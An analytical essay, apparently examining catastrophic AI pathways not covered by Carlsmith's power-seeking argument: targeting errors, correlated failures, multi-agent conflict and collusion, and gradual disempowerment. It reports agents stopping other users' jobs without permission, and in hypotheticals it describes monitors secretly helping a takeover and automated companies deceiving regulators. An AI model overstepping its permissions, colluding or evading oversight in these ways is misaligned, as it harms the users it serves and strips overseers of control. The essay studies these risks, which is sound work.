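Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that operators have so little time to review each target that mistakes are certain. A human who makes the final decision may therefore be responsible for a strike without having had much chance to check it.

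A later test suggests that wrong outputs of this sort are not rare. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes simulated targeting trials by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly classed a primary school in Iran as military 69–72% of the time. The test doesn't show what Maven displayed in February or how often an officer would have accepted such an answer.

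If the officials who blame over-reliance on AI for the Minab strike are right, it shows that people can act on a wrong output with terrible results even when no system involved pursues an objective. But the strike was nowhere near existential in scale, and it is not evidence that an error of this type could destroy humanity's future.

### Many institutions relying on one model

A single wrong answer usually does limited damage because other people, using other methods, get the answer right. This protection weakens when many institutions depend on the same model. If the model has a flaw that shows up only in unusual conditions, and all the institutions face those conditions at once, they all make the same mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls these failures correlated and traces them to shared models, infrastructure and decision-making procedures.

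Suppose ten countries forecast electricity demand with ten different programs, and each program has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten programs fail badly in the same year is one in 10²⁰. If all ten countries use the same program and it fails in every country at once, the chance is 1%. Both cases average one national failure per decade, so someone who looked only at each country's safety record would see no difference. Real programs are never fully independent, since developers often train them on similar data, so the real difference in risk would be smaller.

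A shared failure can also spread to institutions that never used the model. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in unforeseen ways even if each part seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a supply chain with so little slack that a minor disruption sets off a general collapse. AI agents with different owners can also cause harm by reacting to one another, but a shared model can cause harm without such interaction.

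Damage from a shared failure could easily exceed $1 trillion. If this were the only damage, premise 4 would still be false, because no system would have sought power.

### Failure through incompetence

Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour leaves out mistakes. Chin similarly separates models that succeed at something we don't want from models that fail at the intended task. Carlsmith compares misalignment to a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target, and mistakes to a nuclear plant that melts down. If Maven did recommend the school, its error was more like the meltdown, because its users wanted military targets and it recommended something else.

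This exclusion covers more cases than the other two mechanisms because it also applies to APS systems. For example, a government might ask a highly capable planner to cool the climate by releasing particles into the atmosphere. The planner could have exactly the objective its designers intended, but misjudge the chemistry and ruin harvests around the world for years. Although the system planned and understood power, this disaster would not count toward premise 4 because the system was not misaligned.

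In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts this consequence and gives an odder example. Bob wants as many paperclips as possible, and he builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as he keeps trying to make paperclips, even when his efforts reduce the number of paperclips or kill Bob.

Carlsmith also considers dropping the word "alignment" and studying catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. The argument would then cover catastrophes caused by incompetence, but he would need another reason to expect them. His main reason for expecting a catastrophe is that power helps an agent achieve almost any objective, which gives no grounds for expecting a well-meaning system to make an enormous mistake.

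### Can people stop it in time?

Carlsmith argues that systems that don't seek power can be contained, and so set aside, because each is limited to the power it already has and won't resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he says, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up, as a capable power-seeking system would.

This argument is strong for harm that builds up gradually. If a medical classifier starts missing tumours, doctors will eventually see the results and can stop using it, since it won't hide its error rate or copy itself to another hospital.

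The argument applies less to the people around the system, who may resist on its behalf. A company may not want to withdraw a profitable product, and an army may not want to give up a tool that lets it strike 1,000 targets in a day. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm. At Minab, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Torpey. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released its review, a delay the software did not cause.

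Irreversible harm is harder to contain, because people must notice and correct the error before the damage becomes permanent. Even a system that doesn't resist being switched off can cause such harm if there is no time to switch it off. Suppose a classifier falsely reports an incoming nuclear attack, and a president responds by launching missiles, which nobody can recall. The classifier could only display a warning, but because the president believed it, its influence was in practice as great as the president's. A system limited to the power it already has can therefore do much more harm than that limit suggests.

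Damage can also become permanent because nobody notices it. If regulators around the world approved a chemical based on one model's safety prediction, and the chemical slowly made people infertile, the harm might spread for decades before anyone identified the cause. This example is far-fetched, but it satisfies both of Carlsmith's conditions. The model has no power beyond the trust people place in it and would never resist correction.

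In another footnote, Carlsmith mentions a closer analogy than contamination, which is pathogens, computer viruses and imagined self-copying nanomachines. These all spread by replicating, but lack the intelligence of a power-seeking agent. Once an AI system has contributed to releasing one of them, whether by accident or by helping someone build a biological weapon, turning off the AI doesn't stop the spread. People then have to contain what was released, which may be much harder to stop than the AI.

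A disaster that nobody can undo is usually not an existential one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this distinction. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and some could adapt after an unprecedented global disaster. An existential outcome requires recovery to fail as well. Carlsmith's point about resistance applies here too, because a power-seeking system might hunt survivors and block their attempts to rebuild, while survivors of a mistaken nuclear war would face no such intelligent opponent.

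The better reason to expect a low existential risk from non-planning systems is that humanity is hard to destroy by accident. Containment is a weaker reason, because people may not always correct such a system in time. Carlsmith's original figures give a 94.9% probability that at least one premise fails. If one in a thousand of those futures ended in an existential catastrophe of this type, the total risk would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If one in a hundred did, it would rise by nearly one point. Carlsmith gives no estimate of this rate, and his adjustment of a point or two doesn't include it.

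### Where does planning begin?

The size of this omitted pathway depends partly on what counts as planning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares says that any AI that can design a device to do a specific job in the real world is planning in pursuit of an objective, which is a much weaker condition than he takes Carlsmith to intend.

Soares explains this with protein engineering. Engineers could train a model to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme, and score it by its average error. Most of the atoms are in the middle of the molecule, so the model would mostly learn to place those. But the enzyme's function may depend on a few atoms at the site where it binds to other molecules, so a model with a good average score could be useless to a designer. A system that produces working designs must somehow have concentrated on the questions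 that matter for the result. Soares calls this concentration planning. He doesn't care whether the system controls machinery or only produces drawings that people build from.

Carlsmith was fairly sympathetic, but asked whether this sort of planning would lead a system to seek power. He thought it might be "sphexish", after a wasp whose behaviour looks purposeful but follows a rigid routine. Squirrels, for example, bury nuts for the winter without taking every other step that might help them survive it. Similarly, an AI system might produce, in a single pass, a design for a device that a second system would rate as likely to work. The first system would affect the world when people built the device, but nothing would have shaped the design to help that system take over.

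Soares replied that a system able to produce plans that work is already close to the dangerous kind. He also thought that anyone who could reliably give it such a narrow goal would have solved the hard part of alignment. He agreed that a sphexish (mechanical and unreflective) way to build devices powerful enough to protect the world should become the top priority if one existed, but he didn't expect one to be feasible.

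On Soares's reading, the design program is a planner, while on Carlsmith's it is one only if it chooses designs to promote an objective. The premises cover some additional catastrophes on Soares's broader reading, but the program would also need strategic awareness to be an APS system, and premise 4 would still require it to seek power because of a flaw in its objectives. If the program makes an error without seeking power and the device poisons a continent, the premises do not cover the catastrophe on either reading.

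Programs that do not plan strategically on their own can also count as one planner when they work together, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive. He credits the idea for this sort of example to Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who also reviewed his report. Garfinkel doubted that conclusions about single systems apply to such collections. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he pointed out that thousands of people using many separate pieces of software, rather than any one individual, do "engineering" on the scale of the International Space Station. He expected automated engineering to remain modular to a significant degree.

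If advanced AI takes the form of a loose network of thousands of separate models, several of the usual arguments about AI risk may apply poorly. Comparisons with institutions would be more useful than comparisons with human psychology and evolution. It would matter less that neural networks are hard to see inside, and more that large organisations are hard to understand. Serious problems might come from how people connected the models, even if each one was trained well. Garfinkel was more optimistic about this situation, partly because keeping humans involved at certain points would be a more promising safeguard. He suggested defining APS systems to exclude such networks.

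Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a very large human would often be wrong. He still warned against concluding that modular systems avoid all the problems he describes. Much of the useful thinking might happen inside the modules, and people could end up with both opaque networks and an opaque organisation. He thought modularity matters only if it makes a system easier to understand or control.

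Suppose an automated company consists of hundreds of separate models. No single model seeks power, but together they deceive regulators, buy critical infrastructure and finally take control from everyone. Carlsmith can count the company as one APS system, and the takeover can satisfy his premises if the company's behaviour comes from a flaw in the objectives that the models jointly pursue. Under Garfinkel's narrower definition, the company might not be an APS system, and the takeover would then belong to the residual.

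Adding people to the network complicates this further. Carlsmith counts organisations that consist mainly of human agents, such as nations and corporations, as human, so an army that uses Maven is a human organisation, not an AI system. But he also says that if a person's role in a process doesn't meaningfully constrain it, it may not matter whether a human or a machine fills that role. If officers approved every target without looking, the case for treating the software as a mere tool would be much weaker.

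These choices don't change how likely a catastrophe is, but an estimator has to use the same one throughout the chain. Someone might use Soares's broad sense of planning to conclude that premise 1 is nearly certain, then imagine a single scheming mind when judging premises 3 and 4. The product of the probabilities would be too high, because the broad category includes many design programs that would be far easier to make safe than a scheming mind.

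## Harm from interactions among many AI systems

A group of AI systems can do harm even if every member is competent and pursues the goal its owner gave it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, demonstrated this with two language models trained to drive. One had learned the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Both models were trying to let the ambulance through, so inspecting either one's objective would not have revealed the problem. Chin puts risks of this kind in a separate class because nobody can trace the harm to a single agent.

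### One system for one person, or many for many

In 2020 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed sorting delegation problems by how many people and how many AI systems they involve. In single-single delegation, one person gives a task to one system, and the difficulty is getting the system to do what that person intends. In multi-single delegation, several people share one system. In multi-multi delegation, many people rely on many systems, which also have to interact with one another.

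Carlsmith says his report is about the first two. He notes that Critch wants researchers to focus on multi-multi delegation, but disagrees. Carlsmith would feel "substantially better" about the whole situation if someone solved the single-single problem, though he does not argue for this view.

In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Critch's most obvious examples are wars and economies. For instance, if one company refuses to cut corners on safety, a competitor may cut them and take its customers. Improving one agent's behaviour may therefore change who does the harm without preventing it.

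### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups into three types, according to what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together, as the driving models did. It can also happen because agents are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could finish all eight of their jobs only if at least six agents chose one option and at least two chose another. When each agent in a group saw a different random number, rather than all nine seeing the same one as before, the choices within each group became more varied, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. The overall popularity of the first option hardly changed, so looking only at the average agent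 would have missed the improvement.

Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Wars usually fit this description, and so does overfishing. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when the countries began on neutral terms.

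Collusion is cooperation that we don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The programs may have learned that undercutting each other doesn't pay, which benefits the stations' owners at drivers' expense.

Miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another, though it may persist where there is no time to communicate. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents could make the results worse.

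### Ten faithful agents and one lake

Suppose ten companies fish the same lake. Each has an AI agent that directs its boats and tries to catch as much as possible for it. The lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, and after each season the remaining fish increase by 25%, up to that limit. If each company catches 20 tonnes a season, 800 tonnes remain and grow back to 1,000, so the companies can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely.

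However, each company's boats can catch 40 tonnes. If an agent leaves one tonne in the lake, its owner catches one tonne less now. That tonne grows to 1.25 tonnes by the next season, but all ten companies fish for it, so the owner can expect only about 0.125 tonnes back. As long as an agent expects the others to fish at full capacity, it serves its owner best by doing the same. The table shows the results, in tonnes, if all ten do this.

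| Season | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 750 |
| 2 | 750 | 400 | 350 | 438 |
| 3 | 438 | 400 | 38 | 47 |
| 4 | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

Each company catches about 125 tonnes in total before the lake is empty. If each had caught 20 tonnes a season, it would have passed that total in the seventh season, and the lake would still have been full.

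If one agent cut its catch to 20 tonnes a season, or its owner switched it off completely, the lake would still run out in the fourth season. Cutting the catch would also leave that owner with 60 tonnes from the first three seasons instead of 120. This matters for Carlsmith's argument that people can contain systems that don't resist correction. All ten agents would accept being switched off, but each owner has a reason not to be the first to switch its agent off.

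The companies could save the lake by agreeing on a quota, and their agents might help. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search through more possible compromises than people can, monitor agreements and act as mediators. This help is probably the best reason to agree with Carlsmith that solving single-single alignment would make the situation much better. But a quota works only if the companies can detect and punish cheating. The same incentives that emptied the lake also give each company a reason to buy a better agent and outfish the rest.

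Some evidence suggests that language models fall into this trap. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 test, GovSim, in which groups of agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Those models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

### Which premise fails first

Carlsmith compares a system's behaviour with its designers' intentions. Nobody intended to empty the lake, but every agent had the objective its owner chose, so none of them was misaligned in this sense. If the designers meant each agent to put its owner first, an agent that left fish for competitors against its owner's wishes would be misaligned. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that a system can also be misaligned by serving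 one group at the expense of others, even if it does exactly what that group wants. This is a reasonable way to use the word, and under it the agents' objectives could be considered flawed, because agents that cared about all ten companies would have left more fish.

A similar case has rival governments instead of fishing companies, and weapons instead of boats. Each government has a military agent that serves it faithfully, but together the agents escalate a dispute into a war that ruins civilisation. If safe systems were not much harder to build than unsafe ones, premise 3 is the first to fail. If they were much harder to build but the developers succeeded anyway, premise 4 is the first to fail, since the damage did not happen "because of problems with their objectives".

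In futures where premise 3 is the first to fail, people have strong incentives to use AI planners and can make them safe without much extra work, so they would probably use many of them. With Carlsmith's original numbers, if one in a hundred of these futures ended in a catastrophe caused by interactions among aligned agents, the total risk would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual rate. Progress on alignment could increase this part of the risk by making people more willing to hand decisions to AI, while still reducing the risk overall.

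### A team with one goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, the AI had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers wanted the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

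In one version of the experiment, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. All nine ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models and typically ran each version about 30 times per model.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone would not have predicted either result, nor would running the other task.

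A program that treats fewer patients scores lower on safety but saves money, which was the other goal, so a low safety score here is not simply a mistake. It is worrying that the same model made a different trade-off in a team, although nobody had changed its objective.

Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. The coders in a team mostly kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing sick patients. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap was 4 points.

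This is good evidence for the explanation, with two caveats. A Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts after being told how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgments. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

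### Agents with different owners

The agents in that experiment all worked for the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people. In its 77 scenarios, users compete for a computing budget, clinic appointments, a place in a software release, or a say in a group order or booking. The paper compares one agent that serves everyone with a team in which each user has a separate agent.

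In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs than their shared budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. With the weaker Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Like the fishing companies, these agents had conflicting interests, but many of them did nothing, so greed doesn't seem to have been the main problem. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. But runs with this interference usually had better results for the group, perhaps because one agent was setting priorities.

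In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. The researchers then reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

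The clinic results also suggest that separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent. Teams using GPT-5.6-sol were only 4 points behind a single agent when patients gave all their information in one call, but 36 points behind when the information was spread over several calls. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

### How far this is from catastrophe

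Nothing in either experiment came close to a catastrophe. In the worst outcomes, simulated patients went without treatment, and the researchers could usually improve results by appointing a leader or changing a rule. Most of the failures also seem preventable with better models or software, so they are weak evidence for what happens in the lake, where every agent is already doing its job well.

Paliskara and colleagues say that conflict among agents could cause a catastrophe, and they mention real harm by groups of agents, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. For an existential catastrophe, though, the agents would need control over something like weapons or food supplies, and people would have to fail to step in before the damage became permanent.

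The limits of the remedies are a better reason for concern than the failures themselves. A safety lead works because someone has the authority to appoint one. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have no leader, and this is especially likely where the stakes are highest. For example, nobody can put one agent in charge of the AI agents used by rival countries' armies, as a software company can with its own agents.

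### What "in aggregate" covers

Carlsmith's defenders could reply that premise 5 covers groups of AI systems, because it counts power-seeking "in aggregate". Carlsmith writes that many separate deployments, each with a small risk, can add up to a catastrophe, even if the misaligned systems compete with one another. He compares this to chimpanzees, which have little power relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

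This answers the objection for large numbers of misaligned systems but not for large numbers of aligned ones, because premise 5 adds up only the power-seeking described in premise 4, which has to come from flawed objectives. An aligned military agent may well seek power, but for its government and as its designers intended. A thousand such agents could start a war, and none of their power-seeking would count toward the total in premise 5.

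Other cases are less obvious. Collusion can fall on either side, depending on whether the agents betray the people they work for. The examples in the table assume that the agents are APS systems and that people have strong incentives to build them.

| Catastrophe | Does premise 5 cover it? | First failed premise |
|---|---|---|
| Many misaligned systems each take some power, until people have almost none. | Yes | None |
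| AI monitors secretly help the systems they are supposed to watch to take over. | Yes, because the monitors are misaligned too | None |
| Aligned agents of rival governments escalate a dispute into a ruinous war. | No | 3 or 4 |
| A team of aligned agents releases a deadly pathogen because each left the safety check to another. | No | 3 or 4 |
| Misaligned systems do $2 trillion of damage, and aligned military agents then start a ruinous war in the confusion. | No | 5 |

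A group of AI systems might also develop a goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues consider this possible but call current understanding of it "rudimentary at best". Carlsmith allows a collection of programs to count as one planner, so a group that had such a goal and sought power could satisfy his premises. But anyone who counts such groups under premise 5 must also count them under premise 3. Building a safe system would then mean making the whole group safe, which may be much harder than making each member safe.

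## Gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of the future without a war, an accident or another newsworthy event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could permanently disempower humanity through ordinary decisions to have machines do what people used to do. This would not require any AI system to seek power, and the economy might grow every year during the process.

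### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these institutions can't work without people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a belief needs someone to hold it. If AI can fill these roles, institutions may drift away from what people want, and people will have less leverage to correct them.

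In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate, and AI may do both. Companies that kept people in charge would then fall behind faster competitors, and there would be less reason to train anyone for work that AI was about to take. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could be misleadingly reassuring.

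For governments, the closest precedent is a state funded by oil. It depends less on its citizens' taxes, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also automate the work of its police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. The precedent is suggestive, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

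The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, a harmful ideology usually died out with the community it ruined. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology alive without human believers. The main example so far is Sydney, a volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became famous in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the actual harm was small.

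Companies can influence the governments that regulate them, which weakens the objection that these institutions keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People keep their standard of living, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This is probably the most important step in the argument, because redistribution is the first remedy most people would suggest.

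Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say, and most economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs, which could end in extinction.

### Measurable goals, automated companies and accumulated damage

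Paul Christiano described a similar process in a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*. Its first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A company can measure how long customers use its app much more easily than whether the app improves their lives. As *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* explains the idea, this gap is larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions, so AI would push the measurable goals well past the point where they match what people want. The critic doubted that this was likely enough to worry about, but considered none of the objections decisive. In the second part of Christiano's post, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which can cause a sudden breakdown. Carlsmith's premises cover much of the second part but may miss the first entirely.

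Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which companies automate their management, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web, and no longer have a commercial reason to keep people alive.

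A commenter asked where this story goes wrong for the shareholders. The commenter argued that a company loyal to its owners could automate just as fully, join the same trades and grow just as fast, and the owners could then spend the proceeds as they liked. Critch replied that companies with no aim beyond acquiring more resources tend to outcompete those with other aims.

If loyal companies can reinvest as quickly as their rivals and spend the money later, caring about people costs them little. But ownership may not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Unlike AI systems, those entrepreneurs were human and needed food and housing too.

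Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account (2025) has a more violent ending. As Jedlička summarizes it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI causes many lesser harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations. These wear down society's resilience until some event sets off an irreversible collapse.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world suffers one severe shock per decade, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The risk over 50 years is about 0.5%. If weaker institutions raise the chance to 2% per shock, the 50-year risk rises to almost 10%, even though the shocks are no more frequent or severe. If the final shock is a natural pandemic, an estimator looking for AI disasters might not count the collapse.

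### The scenario against the six premises

Premises 1 and 2 are probably true if AI gradually replaces people throughout the economy and government. Systems that could replace managers, officials and generals would almost certainly include APS systems, and competition would create the incentive to deploy them. Kasirzadeh's account is an exception, because much weaker programs could do the damage it describes.

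Premise 3 may well be false, since the mechanism doesn't require alignment to be difficult. Even if premise 3 is true, premise 4 can still fail, because the systems can all do what their owners ask. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* later described loss of control as the extreme case of behaviours such as resisting shutdown, ignoring instructions and seeking unauthorised resources, but humans can lose influence gradually without any of these. The dollar threshold is also a poor way to detect this kind of loss, since GDP could be rising quickly.

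The outcome could still match premise 5, with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered. In his replies to Ben Garfinkel's review for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith said he would count a future as disempowerment if nobody persecutes people but they lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends, especially on a cosmic scale. So even relative disempowerment might be severe enough. But premise 5 covers only disempowerment by misaligned power-seeking, which is absent in this scenario. Premise 6 refers to the same disempowerment, so it doesn't cover this scenario either, although Carlsmith's reasons for calling an unchosen loss of power a catastrophe would still apply.

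Similar events could satisfy the premises if the AI systems had different motives. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services, and he lists making people more reliant on AI as a possible form of power-seeking. A system's behaviour counts as misaligned power-seeking if it encourages that reliance because of a flaw in its objectives, but not if people come to rely on it simply because it is good at its job. An outside observer might find it very hard to tell these cases apart.

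With Carlsmith's original numbers, premise 3 or 4 is the first to fail in 38.5% of futures. If 1% of those futures ended in gradual, permanent disempowerment by 2070, the total risk would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. If 13% did, the risk calculated from the six premises would roughly double.

Critch's own estimate is far higher. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which he gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. A 50% chance can't fit into a 38.5% share of futures even if every one of them ends badly, so someone who accepts Critch's figure has to reject some of Carlsmith's. If premises 1 and 2 are set to 100%, premise 3 or 4 is the first to fail in 74% of futures, which is enough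 to fit Critch's figure. But about two thirds of those futures would have to end in the extinction he describes, which seems very high for a process that people would have years to notice.

A gradual loss of influence has no obvious date, so it is hard to say whether it happens before the 2070 deadline. People might pass the point of no return in 2060 and not suffer until 2100. An estimator would count this case only if they dated the catastrophe by the point of no return rather than by the suffering. Dating it that way fits the definition of existential catastrophe better, since the definition concerns humanity's potential, but it requires judging when recovery stopped being possible.

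### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted progress in AI and describe a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In Jedlička's view, their accounts include only feedback loops that make things worse, and leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

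This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios are built, especially since neither includes a way to estimate how often resistance would succeed. But it is too strong when applied to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against excessive automation, and explain why these might fail. A country that restrained AI could fall behind one that didn't, and the more money a rule cost companies, the harder they would try to get around it. They also think people can still intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

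Carlsmith points out that countries have held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Climate change is a less encouraging example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem keeps getting worse. Gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change, because the activity that causes it is profitable and spread across the whole economy.

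Carlsmith's hopes for correction rest partly on high-profile failures, which he expects to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. A gradual loss of influence might never produce such a failure. Company safety tests may not detect it either. Chin lists gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks, and leading AI companies typically include only the sudden kind among the risks they base their capability tests on.

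Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. If he is right, a smooth decline in human influence is less likely, but other disasters are more likely. If, for example, conflict broke out before anyone could build APS systems, premise 1 would be the first to fail.

Another reply is that aligned AI would warn people that their influence was shrinking and help them respond. Carlsmith has said that his central concern is getting safe, superintelligent help with the transition to advanced AI. The reply is strongest if alignment turns out to be easy, and much of this pathway's probability also lies in those cases.

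Kulveit and colleagues answer that every AI system can follow its instructions while society as a whole drifts away from human interests. A warning solves the problem if people are losing influence because they haven't noticed, but it does much less if the cause is competition, since a manager who hears the warning may still have to automate or go out of business. AI would then have to help people reach agreements and enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this reply, since their proposed remedies include AI delegates that argue for people's interests. The reply is a good reason to expect a lower risk, as long as the help arrives while people still have enough power to use it.

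### Power that people hand over willingly

Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted him to pay more attention to the possibility that humans give AI systems power voluntarily. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument no physicist can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things AI could do for them. Each approval may be reasonable, even if a thousand of them leave people unable to understand or direct their own science.

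In his review, Garfinkel raised a harder case from Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human minds do nearly all the work and run the economy. He asked whether humanity would count as unintentionally disempowered in such a world. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether the emulations count as human and on how intentional the change was. If the emulations took over through mutually beneficial trades, but most humans would have rejected the result on reflection, he considered it "kind of an edge case" for his definitions. He added that such cases could well matter in practice.

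A reader commenting on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* asked Carlsmith about AI systems that receive legal rights and slowly and lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and political power, while humans continue to thrive. Carlsmith called this a takeover, but a bad one only if the resulting future was very low in value. In that case he would also call the systems practically PS-misaligned, even though they behaved well. He saw some reason to reserve that label for systems that seek power uncooperatively, and under that definition the same systems would count as aligned.

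The broad definition counts a lawful transfer of power with a terrible result as misaligned power-seeking, which brings it into the premise chain, while the narrow definition leaves it in the residual. Under the broad definition, the transfer could satisfy premise 4, because Carlsmith gives the $1 trillion figure only as an example of high impact. An estimator who uses this definition should also raise the probability of premise 3, since a safe system must then avoid even lawful behaviour that would lead to a terrible future.

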